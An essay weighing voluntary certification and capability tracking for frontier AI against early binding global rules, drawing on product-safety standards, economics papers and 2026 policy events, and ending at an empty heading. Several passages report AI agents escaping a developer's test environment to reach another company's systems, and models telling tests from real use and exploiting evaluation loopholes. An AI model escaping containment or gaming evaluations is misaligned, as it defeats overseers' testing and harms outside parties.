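# Voluntary certification and capability tracking for frontier AI before binding global rules

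## What are certification and capability tracking, and what are they meant to stand in for?

Governments, AI companies and researchers disagree about when the world should adopt binding rules for the most capable AI systems. Some would wait until people understand how these systems fail, while others would start now with two measures that need no treaty. One is voluntary certification, in which an independent body states in writing that a system or its developer meets a published standard. The other is capability tracking, which means measuring what AI systems can do, repeatedly and on comparable scales.

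People who want to build voluntary certification schemes now disagree about their purpose. Some want certification to take the place of early law. Alexandru Voica of the AI video company Synthesia, in an interview with CEPA, a Washington policy institute, complained that "rigid, prescriptive regimes like the EU AI Act" struggle to keep pace with the technology, whereas standards had given companies some structure. Others want certification to prepare for law, so that tests and trained testers are ready by the time legislators agree. Both groups could support the same scheme for years, then disagree once a bill is proposed. Critics of both groups think voluntary schemes are too weak for the job and binding rules are already late.

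Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems built on them. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference, also includes models that lead in one specialised field, and sets no fixed threshold of size or computing power. The frontier moves when models improve, and it can also move when someone gives a model new tools and permissions. Any standard for frontier AI therefore applies to a product that will look different within a year or two.

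A failure mode is a distinct way a system can cause harm or stop doing what it should. For example, an AI agent, meaning a system that plans and carries out tasks with tools, can escape its developer's test environment. According to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*, this happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped containment during an evaluation and reached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Other failure modes are much less clear. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh judge that nobody yet understands well enough what conditions could trigger catastrophic risks, and the case for waiting relies on such gaps in understanding.

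### From a written standard to a mark on a coffee maker

Most of the remaining terms come from product safety, where ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), an international vocabulary, defines them. They are easiest to follow with a single example, such as an electric coffee maker sold in the United States.

A standard is a published, agreed specification of what a product, process or organisation must do. For example, UL 1082 is the standard for coffee makers. According to UL Standards & Engagement's *Household Electric Coffee Makers and Brewing-Type Appliances UL 1082*, it covers portable coffee makers, percolators and urns rated at 120 volts or less, as well as kettles and soup warmers that people lift and tilt to pour. It excludes appliances that hold more than 250 ounces and anything meant for outdoor use.

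Appliance safety standards are built up through revisions. In March 2017 a revision of UL 1082 added a Handle Dynamic Load Test for vessels from which people pour hot drinks, with an exception for those whose handle and body are moulded as one continuous piece. The test presumably guards against a handle breaking and spilling hot coffee on someone. According to Intertek's *Household Electric Coffee Makers and Brewing-Type Appliances UL 1082 Updated Notice*, the new edition took effect in October 2018. By then the standard was already in its sixth edition. Standards bodies therefore publish appliance standards before they have a complete list of failures. This gives some support to starting early with AI, but only limited support, because AI systems change between editions of a standard and the physics of handles does not.

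*ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, warns that a coffee pot standard meant to ensure electrical safety fails if it covers the cord but not the heating element, however carefully the laboratory tests the cord. The primer also favors standards that describe performance over standards that dictate design. A performance standard for a water pipe, for example, states the pressure the pipe must withstand and lets the maker choose copper or steel. The worry that early AI rules would freeze the technology applies most strongly to design standards.

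Next, a laboratory tests samples. Its staff follow a set procedure, measure the characteristics that matter under the standard, and write a report. Testing, in this vocabulary, does not include stating that the product conforms. An audit examines evidence about a product or an organisation against stated criteria, for instance whether a factory keeps proper records, and may or may not end in a certificate. ISO/IEC specify that somebody must define the requirements before the audit begins, a condition that matters a good deal for AI. Without defined requirements, an auditor can report what she finds but has no basis for certifying it.

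Certification is a written statement by an independent body that something meets a stated standard. For example, UL, an American safety certification company, issued a certificate for household cooking appliances to a manufacturer in Foshan, China. The certificate covered only representative samples, which UL had evaluated against two Canadian safety standards. It did not entitle the manufacturer to put the UL mark on its products, which required a separate authorisation tied to follow-up inspections. ISO/IEC also point out that a certificate is not a legal guarantee.

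The follow-up inspections are part of what engineers call surveillance, which means repeating the assessment so that the original statement stays valid. For its own mark, UL (2023) sends field engineers into the factory. They check that the test instruments work and were recently calibrated, pick random samples from current production, and record any nonconformance in a "variation notice". Some certifiers also check products already on the market. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of radio transmitters, for which the US Federal Communications Commission requires private certifiers to obtain samples from suppliers or the market and to report to it every year. If a product no longer meets the requirements, the certifier can suspend or withdraw the certificate.

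Certifiers can themselves be accredited, which means being formally recognised as competent and impartial. Accreditation is voluntary in most countries, though many certifiers seek it to prove their competence, according to *What is certification?* (2021), an explainer from IAF, then the accreditors' international association. Accreditation bodies declare their own compliance with the standard for accreditors. Beyond that, the system relies on peer assessment, in which staff from one accreditation body examine the competence of another.

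Certification and capability tracking can run without a law, whereas licensing is a legal requirement to obtain permission before developing or releasing a system. NTIA's *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), a chapter on AI assurance from an agency of the US Commerce Department, treats licensing as certification that has become compulsory before release. Several organisations that commented, including OpenAI, supported licences for the most capable models. Opponents feared a "regulatory moat" around established companies. NTIA thought it impractical to require certification for every AI system, and wanted any benefit of advance proof weighed against the need to keep market entry easy.

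### Who does the assessing

ISO/IEC classify assessments by the assessor's interest. A developer that tests its own model carries out a first-party assessment, and the statement it then issues is called a declaration. A bank that tests a model before buying it carries out a second-party assessment, because it has a user's interest in the result. Government purchasing offices and regulators that enforce consumer protection law are also second parties. Only a third party, which is independent of the provider and has no user interest, can certify a model.

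Whether an assessment is first-party depends more on who controls the assessor than on which firm the assessor belongs to. A consultant who works on the developer's behalf and under its control is still doing first-party work, even if she has her own firm. This also matters for outside testing of AI. If a developer hires a laboratory and decides what it may examine and publish, the laboratory is less independent than it appears.

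Carnahan and Phelps say that suppliers generally declare their own products' conformity where a nonconforming product would do little harm, where suitable penalties exist for selling one, or where it can be taken off the market. Frontier AI fits these conditions poorly. A nonconforming model could do considerable harm, and penalties depend on laws whose timing is in dispute. Biometric Update also notes that nobody can recall a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) once they leave the provider's control.

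Independence solves only part of the problem, though, because an honest outsider can test the wrong thing as easily as anyone. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says outside assessors have fewer conflicts of interest and a wider range of expertise. But it also warns that it is notoriously hard to construct evaluations that reliably measure what the assessor intends, and that experts agree little about which risks matter most.

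### Why a buyer would care

The economist George Akerlof described the basic problem in 1970 in *The Market for "Lemons"*, with used cars as his example. Suppose half the cars on offer are worth $10,000 and half are worth $4,000, and only the sellers know which is which. A cautious buyer will pay no more than the average, $7,000. At that price the owners of good cars keep them, buyers learn that mostly bad cars are left, and the price falls towards $4,000. Good cars go unsold even though people would have paid for them. A certificate can fix this if the examiner can tell good cars from bad ones and the owner of a bad car cannot get the same certificate.

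Business customers of AI companies are in much the same position as the car buyer. They cannot look inside a model, and a demonstration by the vendor proves little. NTIA expected that a voluntary certification regime, if rigorous and independent enough, would help people navigate the AI market and push developers to compete on trustworthiness. CEPA sees something like this already happening, with certificates that give nervous corporate customers evidence that an outside auditor has reviewed how a company manages AI risk, though not how its models behave.

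The analogy doesn't fully hold, which limits what voluntary certification can do. In Akerlof's market, the person who buys a lemon bears the loss, so buyers have good reason to ask for proof of quality. But some of the harm from frontier AI falls on people who bought nothing. Hugging Face, for example, was not buying a model when OpenAI's agents reached its systems. Customers will pay for assurance against failures that hurt them, but much less reliably when the failures hurt others. Protection for others has to come from elsewhere, such as insurers, public opinion or the law.

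### What tracking adds

Capability tracking means checking every few months whether frontier AI has learned to do something new, which nobody needs to do for a product like a coffee maker. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh describe it as bringing together evaluation research on more than 30 frontier systems.

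In product-safety terms, capability tracking is testing with no requirement attached. It produces a score or a curve, and no system passes or fails. It works like a rule only once somebody sets a capability threshold, a level of measured ability that triggers stated safeguards or decisions. Tracking is easier to begin than certification because people can measure a system's skill at breaking into computers before they agree on how much skill is too much. It is also useful to those who would rather wait, because they need a way to tell whether waiting is still safe. However, a high score on hacking tasks is evidence of how much damage a system could do, and only weak evidence about whether it will.

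### The missing top layer

*A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) places certification at the bottom of five layers, below law, standards, assessment procedures, and the tools and metrics that assessors use. In the paper's example, a law may demand that AI systems be fair, and a standards body then works out what fairness requires. Others settle how to assess it and build the tools, and finally an auditor certifies a particular system.

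An interim scheme, a voluntary arrangement intended to operate until binding rules exist, is this stack without its top layer. It can still include standards, tests and certificates, but developers don't have to take part, and one that fails faces nothing worse than a lost certificate and some bad publicity. People who want certification instead of early law think customers and reputation can supply enough of the missing pressure. People who want it as preparation expect legislators to add the top layer later, using standards that already exist. The European Union provides an example of how standards can be linked to law. In July 2026 its standards bodies published a quality-management standard for high-risk AI. CEPA explains that once the European Commission formally recognises the standard, companies that follow it will be presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the law.

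As of December 2026, no global instrument binds the developers of frontier AI. In September, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Days later, Singapore proposed a UN framework convention on AI safety (Garekar 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). The UN General Assembly has scheduled an informal plenary on responsible AI for 15 December to gather support for a dialogue in May 2027. The European Union and some US states, including California, have binding rules, though the EU has postponed some of its heaviest duties until 2027 and 2028. China and South Korea also have AI rules. The US federal government runs a voluntary process, and states are legislating in the absence of a comprehensive national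 law (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The administration has tried to override the state laws, but not through a statute (Broadband Breakfast 2026, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*). As of 1 December, the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, a leading bill in Congress, still disagreed over its text (Lau, Frame and colleagues 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Britain relies on its existing regulators, Japan has a law that mainly promotes AI, and Singapore keeps to voluntary governance and testing at home.

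## Why might binding global rules be premature?

In April 2026 Fu Hongyu, listed as director of the AI Governance Center at Alibaba's research institute (University of Hong Kong, 2025), told a conference in Hong Kong that "common ignorance" fairly described the situation. "We do not know what is going on and where the technology is going," he said. In *We don't know enough yet about AI to regulate it*, the mathematician and economist Michael Edesess (2026) took this as a reason for governments to wait, arguing that legislators waste their effort if they barely know which dangers a rule should address.

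Fu's remark doesn't by itself favour waiting. Someone who felt just as ignorant could ask developers to stop until they knew more. Getting from ignorance to a delay in lawmaking takes further premises, and in its strongest form the argument runs like this:

1. The important failure modes of frontier AI are unknown or disputed.
2. Rules written for the wrong failures protect people little and cost a lot.
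3. Statutes and treaties are hard to amend, and global treaties are the hardest.
4. The measurements that rules would rely on are immature.
5. Early rules favour the firms that help to write them.

Governments should therefore hold off on binding global rules until they know more about the failures and can measure them better. The premises come from different writers, and several of them would reject this conclusion as it stands.

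### What exactly should wait?

People who call rules premature may be making any of three claims, and the differences matter.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, comes closest to arguing that there should be no rules for AI at all. In *Getting AI Innovation Culture Right*, he asks policymakers to choose between two defaults. Under the precautionary principle, the law presumes a new algorithm is harmful until its maker proves otherwise. Under "permissionless innovation", people may build and sell without asking first. But Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, describe his position as enforcement of existing laws plus "soft law" that helps industry regulate itself. His earlier essay for the Technology Liberation Front, *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), also allows for many hybrids between the two defaults.

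The second claim is that there should be no global rules yet. Dean Ball, then a fellow at the Mercatus Center and two other US policy organisations, makes this claim in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He sees "no path" to global governance at present, but he still wants an American statute under which developers could opt in to certification by private bodies.

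The third claim is that lawmakers should, for now, regulate what people do with AI, not how models are developed. Michael Kratsios (2026), who heads the White House science office, said in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* that rules for particular uses and sectors best allow adoption. Ball thinks rules on use are insufficient. He points out that if criminals used an AI agent to commit 10,000 frauds in a day, the police would have to pursue each case, while the developer might have had little or no duty to prevent any of them.

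A person can, without contradiction, support a strict national law on model development but oppose a treaty, or support a treaty on the military use of AI but oppose licences for developers.

### Unknown failures, and rules for the wrong ones

Ball accepts the first premise, that researchers do not fully understand how AI systems work or how to control them, and adds that they arguably do not even mostly understand. But he also expects that nobody will ever solve these problems perfectly and that people will have to muddle through. If he is right, a government that waits for full understanding before regulating will never regulate. Anyone who argues for waiting therefore has to say how much understanding is enough. Edesess says only that regulation might become advisable as experience accumulates, perhaps at the industry's own request.

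Experts also dispute which failures matter. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain why they don't expect this to change. Insurers can price car accidents from past accidents, and poker players can work out odds from the deck, but forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither a record of similar events nor a precise model. Their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. If one forecaster gives a catastrophe a 10% chance and another gives it 0.1%, the expected losses they calculate differ a hundredfold. A rule that would prevent the catastrophe could then be worth its cost under the first estimate but not under the second.

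Narayanan and Kapoor think the camps are unlikely to agree, so rather than wait for agreement, they prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, whichever camp is right.

The most direct reply to the first premise is that some rules do not require a list of failures. A law can oblige developers to report serious incidents of any kind, defined by the harm done, without predicting the cause. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves support adverse event reporting, transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems and protection for whistleblowers. They note that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, takes its entries from news reports and so misses whatever journalists miss. They also find that remarkably little is known about how malicious people use AI. If developers hold much of the missing evidence, that is a reason to require them to share it. At least one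 failure mode is also already known, since agents escaped OpenAI's test environment in July 2026.

The second premise is about the consequences of error. Edesess illustrates it with Mythos, an Anthropic model that could quickly find bugs in widely used software. Anthropic gave about 50 large technology firms access so they could fix the bugs, and kept the model from the public. Edesess asks how a regulator could have written that arrangement into law beforehand. Probably nobody could have. But a general duty to assess a model before release, and to hold it back while it endangers other people, would have covered Mythos without anyone foreseeing its ability to find bugs. Anthropic also chose to be careful, and the example doesn't show what would happen with a developer that didn't.

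Narayanan and Kapoor have better evidence of the harm mistaken rules do. In a later essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they recall that the US government once treated encryption software as a danger, imposing export controls, proposing compulsory back doors and opening a criminal investigation of a programmer. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Narayanan and Kapoor add that automated tools have been better than humans at finding software flaws for years, and that defenders benefited because anyone could use the tools.

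Narayanan and Kapoor therefore prefer what they call resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. For instance, companies can screen orders for synthetic biology materials, and hospitals can use AI to test their own networks. The alternative is "nonproliferation", which tries to keep powerful capabilities in few hands through licences, export controls or bans on releasing model weights. In the later essay, they estimate that such measures delay the spread of these capabilities by a few months at most, because openly released models follow so closely behind the best closed ones.

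A few months may still help if defenders use them. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that evaluations before release could give defenders time to prepare, and that the early internet's defences came only after 15-year-olds had brought down major websites, damage that government action might have reduced. The writer Derek Thompson, to whom they are responding, thinks AI differs from earlier technologies because its capabilities can surprise even its developers, and that this justifies limits on what companies may sell. Resilience also depends on governments to fund and coordinate it, which Narayanan and Kapoor say the US government has done badly.

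The second premise is therefore a serious objection to licences and bans on release, but a much weaker one to reporting duties, because a reporting duty aimed at the wrong failures wastes only some staff time.

### Rules that are hard to change

A rule that suits the technology when it passes can be outdated three years later. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that regulation tends to fix categories. If a law labels hiring "high-risk", for example, it may put the same burden on software that rejects applicants and software that merely reads scanned text. A law that recognises only "fully automated" and "not fully automated" decisions discourages new forms of human oversight that fall in between. They insist that these are reasons to make regulation flexible, not to avoid it. Edesess goes further and would let an industry consortium set standards first, because it could revise them faster.

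Legislators can keep a statute flexible with a sunset clause, which makes the law expire on a set date unless they renew it. They can also put the aim in the statute and delegate the technical detail, as the European Union does when it relies on standards bodies to work out what its AI Act requires. One drawback of delegation is that it gives influence to whoever sits on the standards committee. The EU's decision to postpone some of the Act's heaviest duties shows that a legal timetable can be changed too, although people go without the protection in the meantime.

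Treaties are hard to correct because many governments must agree to each change, and several may have lost interest. To address this, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, suggested that the UN treat AI somewhat as it treated climate change, starting with a framework convention, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). The 1992 climate convention set out general duties and left binding targets to later agreements, so governments could change the targets without reopening the original text. But the first binding targets took effect only in 2005, which suggests that a treaty is unlikely to bring quick protection. That delay also gives supporters of a treaty a reason to begin early, provided that the first text stays general.

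Ball argues that every country has a right to decide how it uses AI, short of truly catastrophic harm, and he doubts that anyone could enforce even that limit without worldwide surveillance of AI use. This is a persuasive argument against global rules on how AI is used, but a much weaker one against rules on frontier developers because, as Ball notes, only a few firms build frontier systems and they are fairly visible to the law.

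### Measurements that go out of date

Legislators must say which systems a rule covers. Several early proposals set a threshold based on a characteristic of the model, such as the computing power used to train it. According to Ball, developers then began making "reasoning" models, which they train further by reinforcement learning after the main training run, and many existing thresholds would have missed these models even though they were plainly at the frontier. A fixed threshold can also cover too much, because today's frontier models soon become ordinary and the rule then applies to small firms that cannot afford to comply. Models are also hard to measure when developers adjust their weights almost every week.

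Ball proposes regulating the company instead of the model. Rules would cover all of a frontier firm's models, including those it uses only internally, along with its research practices and security. This avoids much of the trouble with thresholds, though someone still has to decide which firms count as frontier firms. The fourth premise, at least in Ball's version, is therefore an argument about how to write rules for developers and gives little reason to have none.

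Narayanan and Kapoor object more broadly that assessing risk in advance suits AI badly, because the risks are so hard to identify before people start using a system. They follow the legal scholars Marchant and Stevens in this. If they are right, the problem applies as much to voluntary certification as to law, since an assessor cannot certify a property that no test can measure.

A firm that fails a badly designed statutory test may lose the right to sell its product, whereas a developer can ignore a voluntary scheme with bad tests. This is a reason to try out pass marks voluntarily before making them compulsory. A law that required developers to run tests and publish the results, without any pass mark, would avoid this problem and give testers the experience they lack.

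### Who benefits from early rules?

Ball bases his case against a central AI regulator on public choice economics, which studies officials, lobbyists and politicians as people with their own interests. Regulated firms know more than the regulator, so the regulator comes to defer to them. Economists call this regulatory capture, and Ball stresses that it can happen without corruption, because officials and company staff meet often and start to see things the same way.

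Ball worries more about lobbying by other industries than by technology companies, which he says have seldom lobbied for rules that keep competitors out. AI threatens the income of lawyers, doctors, teachers, banks and media companies, who are among the most powerful lobbies in American politics. A single regulator with authority over all frontier AI would give them one place to apply pressure. They might ask it to require that a licensed professional review any AI output that competes with the profession's work. Ball thinks elected legislators should settle such conflicts openly, and that an agency with a technical mandate would let them avoid doing so.

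Ball's remaining objections are practical. Regulators of AI will need to use AI, and government agencies adopt new technology slowly. Congress may also underfund the regulator. Ball cites the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces US chip export controls. The bureau lacked funds and used outdated computer systems, even though the controls often had support from both parties. Finally, frontier companies would have to share commercially sensitive information with the regulator, and they may fear that officials will use it against them.

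Some of these objections are weaker than others. Ball acknowledges that the British and American AI safety institutes managed to hire able staff, which suggests that government can do some of this work. Congress could reverse the underfunding. The point about trust is also an argument for compulsion, because a company that fears enforcement is unlikely to volunteer its worst incidents. Ball's own plan needs a government commission to license and audit the private certifiers. That commission would also need money and expertise, though he would give it narrow powers to try to limit the opportunities for lobbying.

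Some in government share the concern about insiders. Kratsios said in India that a focus on "speculative risks" entrenches established companies and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. But delay does not stop insiders from writing the rules. Edesess would have the industry draft the first standards. He recognises that its later lobbying for regulation could be self-serving, but argues that the people who know the industry best also know which rules would work. That may be true, but the position is odd for anyone who accepts the fifth premise. If neither legislators nor industry act, the courts will. Ball notes that tort law, under which victims sue for damages, almost certainly already applies in some form to some harms from AI, so judges and juries with no special expertise may end up writing the first real standards.

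### Which premises support which claim

The premises support the three claims very unevenly.

| Premise | No rules at all | No global rules yet | No rules on model development yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Failures unknown or disputed | Weak, since reporting duties need no list of failures | Some support, against treaties that prescribe safeguards | Some support, against prescribed safeguards |
| 2. Wrong rules cost a lot | Weak, since some rules are cheap | Strong against worldwide licensing | Strong against licences and bans on release |
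| 3. Rules are hard to amend | Weak, since laws can expire | Strong against a detailed treaty | Some support, less where the law delegates detail |
| 4. Measurements are immature | Weak, since much law needs no tests of AI | Strong against shared pass marks | Strong against pass marks, weak against duties to test and publish |
| 5. Early rules favour insiders | Weak, since firms and courts then set the standards | Strong against a single global regulator | Some support, depending on who drafts the rules |

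The argument that binding global rules are premature is strongest against a detailed treaty with fixed thresholds and a single body to enforce them. Only one part of it, the difficulty of getting governments to agree, would also apply to a short treaty that required developers to report incidents.

### Governments that object to more than the timing

The United States opposes global rules outright, for reasons that have little to do with the five premises. In September 2026 Kratsios told the UN Security Council that there was no reason to constrain AI "with new global governance structures" and that each country should legislate for its own people (News, *'US totally rejects' any attempt to control 'superintelligence'*, 2026). Washington had already planned to press the other G20 members not to create new AI oversight bodies (Stan, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, 2026). In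 November President Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that the US opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and would not allow it (Hürriyet Daily News, *US opposes globalist regulation of AI*, 2026).

Trump said he was avoiding deeper cooperation with China because America is ahead. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, according to The Irish Times. Kratsios appeals to national self-determination. Better knowledge of how AI fails would remove neither reason, so the US position differs from an argument for waiting, even if the two lead to the same vote. The US position supports Ball's judgement that a global regime including the United States was out of reach, but it doesn't settle whether other countries should go ahead without it.

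China's government does not share Fu Hongyu's doubts. Its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, asked the Security Council for a consensus-based global framework "at an early date", The Irish Times reports, although China did not join the call for mandatory testing that Norway and Finland organised that month. That call also asks for international reporting of safety incidents. The immaturity of the tests is a problem for mandatory testing but mostly not for incident reporting, and even the US government accepts a little of the reporting demand. In June a State Department official saw possible benefits in coordinating with allies on some security threats, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms,’* (2026). In September Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a hotline through which their governments would alert each other to high-risk AI incidents.

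## When does waiting cost more than acting early?

People who would delay binding rules expect to write better ones later. Even if they are right, waiting could do more harm than good, because harm may come first or the industry may grow too large to control. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, governments can change its course easily, but they don't know what will go wrong. Once they know, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. In one of his examples, a British royal commission in the early 1900s thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they raised on untarred roads. People had already built cities around cars by the time they understood what exhaust fumes did to the air.

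The Collingridge dilemma supports neither early rules nor late ones. Collingridge doubted that forecasting would ever be good enough to escape it, and advised people to prefer decisions they could easily correct.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem for general-purpose AI, which it calls the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, and those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. The report recommends no particular policy, but it says several developers faced the same choice in 2025, when tests could not rule out that new models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. The developers released the models with extra safeguards,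 without waiting for a clear answer.

The case for waiting assumes that evidence improves with time, which is not certain for frontier AI. Bengio and colleagues find that reliable testing before release has become harder, because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. If models get better at this faster than testers get better at countering it, some of the evidence could get worse.

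### Keeping options open

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, studying the development of natural areas, showed why it can be better to postpone an irreversible decision. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a government could flood a valley for a dam. The dam has an even chance of gaining 10 or, if the valley turns out to hold something valuable, losing 8. The average gain is 1, so a government that had to decide today would build. But if a survey next year will show which case is true, the government can wait and build only in the good one. Its expected gain is then 5, minus any loss from the year's delay. Waiting is therefore worth up to 4 more than building now, even to a government that doesn't mind risk.

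Both sides of the AI debate can argue for keeping a government's options open. Irreversible harm from AI would be a reason to restrict the technology now and relax the restriction later, while irreversible rules would be a reason to hold off on making them. If both are irreversible to some degree, the government has to judge which is worse. Courts and officials eventually undid the American controls on encryption, but deaths are permanent. Strict rules can also cause deaths, for example by delaying a medicine that AI would have helped to discover.

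### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. Suppose a binding rule costs society K, including forgone benefits. The technology is dangerous with probability p. If it is, a loss L occurs with probability q before anyone learns of the danger. With probability 1 − q, the government learns of the danger in time and adopts the same rule then, again at cost K.

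Binding now costs K whatever happens. Waiting costs nothing if the technology is safe, so its expected cost is:

p[qL + (1 − q)K]

If p = 0.2, q = 0.5 and L = 20K, waiting costs 0.2 × (10K + 0.5K) = 2.1K, while binding now costs K. With the other values unchanged, waiting costs less than binding now if p falls below about 0.095 or L falls below 9K.

Now suppose the government waits but spends c on capability tracking, which cuts q to 0.1. Waiting then costs c + 0.2 × (2K + 0.9K), or c + 0.58K, which is better than binding now if c is below 0.42K. If c is between 0.42K and 1.52K, waiting with tracking is still better than waiting without it, but binding now is better than either.

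This assumes that the government acts as soon as it learns of the danger. Suppose instead that agreeing on a law takes years, with a further 30% chance of the loss occurring in that time. The total chance of the loss occurring before the law is agreed is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 37%, and waiting costs about 1.6K even if tracking is free. Tracking is better than binding rules now only if it brings that total below about 21%. Anyone who relies on tracking therefore needs a quick way to act on bad results, such as a law that already states what developers must do at a given capability threshold.

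Legislators may also write the early rule to prevent the wrong failure. If the rule prevents only a share e of the early loss, binding now costs K + pq(1 − e)L, which here equals 3K − 2eK. This is less than the cost of waiting without tracking only if e exceeds 0.45. The formula also assumes that the government can correct the rule for free once it discovers the real danger. If replacing the rule costs another K, e has to exceed 0.5.

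A treaty that leaves out some of the main developers, like a badly aimed rule, prevents only part of the loss. While the United States opposes global rules, e could be low for any treaty, however well its drafters understand AI. A national law in the United States, where most frontier developers work, might prevent more of the loss.

The example treats the loss as a single event of known size, leaves out discounting and risk aversion, and assumes that an early rule takes effect at once. It also leaves out the law that follows a disaster, which may be much harsher than the one legislators would have passed beforehand. And it assumes that an early rule doesn't change how fast people learn about the danger, which economists have modelled in detail and disagree about.

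### Does society learn by waiting or by using AI?

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. With probability μ a disaster is coming, meaning that the new technology turns out to have many harmful uses. If so, it arrives at an average rate λ, and each sector that has already switched gets stuck with the new technology with probability η. The damage is proportional to how capable the technology has become. Society learns simply as time passes, because each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming. Bayes' rule gives the speed at which the probability falls:

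dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

A planner who wants to maximize output net of damage should move a sector to the new technology once the extra output today exceeds μ × λ × η × D, where D is the discounted loss from being stuck with the technology after a disaster. Because μ falls over time, the planner starts with the least dangerous sectors and adds others, slowly at first and then faster.

In the paper's illustration, μ starts at 20%, and a disaster, if there is one, takes 20 years to arrive on average. Half of the sectors using the technology cannot switch back, and the damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. After 20 years without a disaster, μ has fallen to about 8%. If the old technology grows at 2% a year, full adoption of the new one takes about 40 years when the new one grows at 2.6%, and almost 60 years when it grows at 3.8%.

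Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons why a better technology should spread more slowly. The potential damage grows along with the technology, and more of the benefit lies in the distant future, so a short delay sacrifices relatively little. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the new technology's output, a better technology should instead spread faster.

Without regulation, firms adopt new technology too fast because they bear only part of the damage it causes. They may also adopt it in the wrong sectors first. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. They propose taxes that differ by sector or, where those are impractical, a "regulatory sandbox" that lets low-damage sectors use the technology and keeps it out of the others until a set date. Their model therefore supports early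 binding rules on the use of AI, but it doesn't include treaties or voluntary certificates. A voluntary scheme would have to make firms take account of damage to others to have the same effect.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, gets different results by assuming that harm is discovered only if people use AI, and that wider use makes discovery more likely. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods and, if it is harmful, damage of 3. A planner who puts the chance of harm at 40% expects to lose 0.2 in the first period if she adopts AI fully, but she also finds out whether it is harmful. She then keeps it only if it is harmless, which gives her a 60% chance of gaining 1 in the second period. That expected gain of 0.6 outweighs the first-period loss (ignoring discounting), so she should adopt at once.

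Gans calls this "learning by doing" and Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption "lab learning", and compares each with a world in which nobody learns anything. An optimist here is a planner who would adopt AI even without learning more, and a pessimist is one who would not.

| How society learns | If it can abandon AI later | If it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| By using AI | Adopt faster | Optimists adopt more slowly, pessimists may adopt faster |
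| In the lab | No change | Optimists adopt more slowly, pessimists don't change |

The two papers therefore disagree mainly about where knowledge comes from. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early adoption might speed up learning, which could justify experiments in a few sectors. Gans finds that irreversibility makes an optimist more cautious under either kind of learning.

Which assumption fits frontier AI depends on the type of failure. Gans thinks lab tests work well when the process under study works the same way outside the lab, as with drugs and building codes, and less well when human behaviour matters. For example, a lab test can show that students cheat with generative AI, but not how schools will adapt over the following years. He is mainly concerned with job losses, misinformation and cybersecurity threats, from which a society can usually recover. If a failure could kill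 a great many people, learning by doing would mean suffering those deaths. Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, a plain-language version of Gans's case, recommends small experiments while people can still limit the damage. Such experiments work for failures that also appear on a small scale.

OpenAI's escaped agents don't fit either model well. The failure was discovered in an evaluation, as in lab learning, but it had already harmed another company. Capability tracking is an attempt at lab learning. Gans considers better lab methods a promising policy aim because they may be the cheapest way to learn, but the problems with testing that Bengio and colleagues report make this aim less promising.

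Both models also treat the absence of bad news as evidence of safety. This is reasonable if the technology stays much the same from year to year. But if each generation of AI systems brings new ways to fail, ten years without a disaster are only weak evidence that the next generation is safe. Acemoglu and Lensman let the damage grow with the technology but hold the disaster's arrival rate constant, so their model may overstate how reassuring those years are.

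### Failures that allow no second attempt

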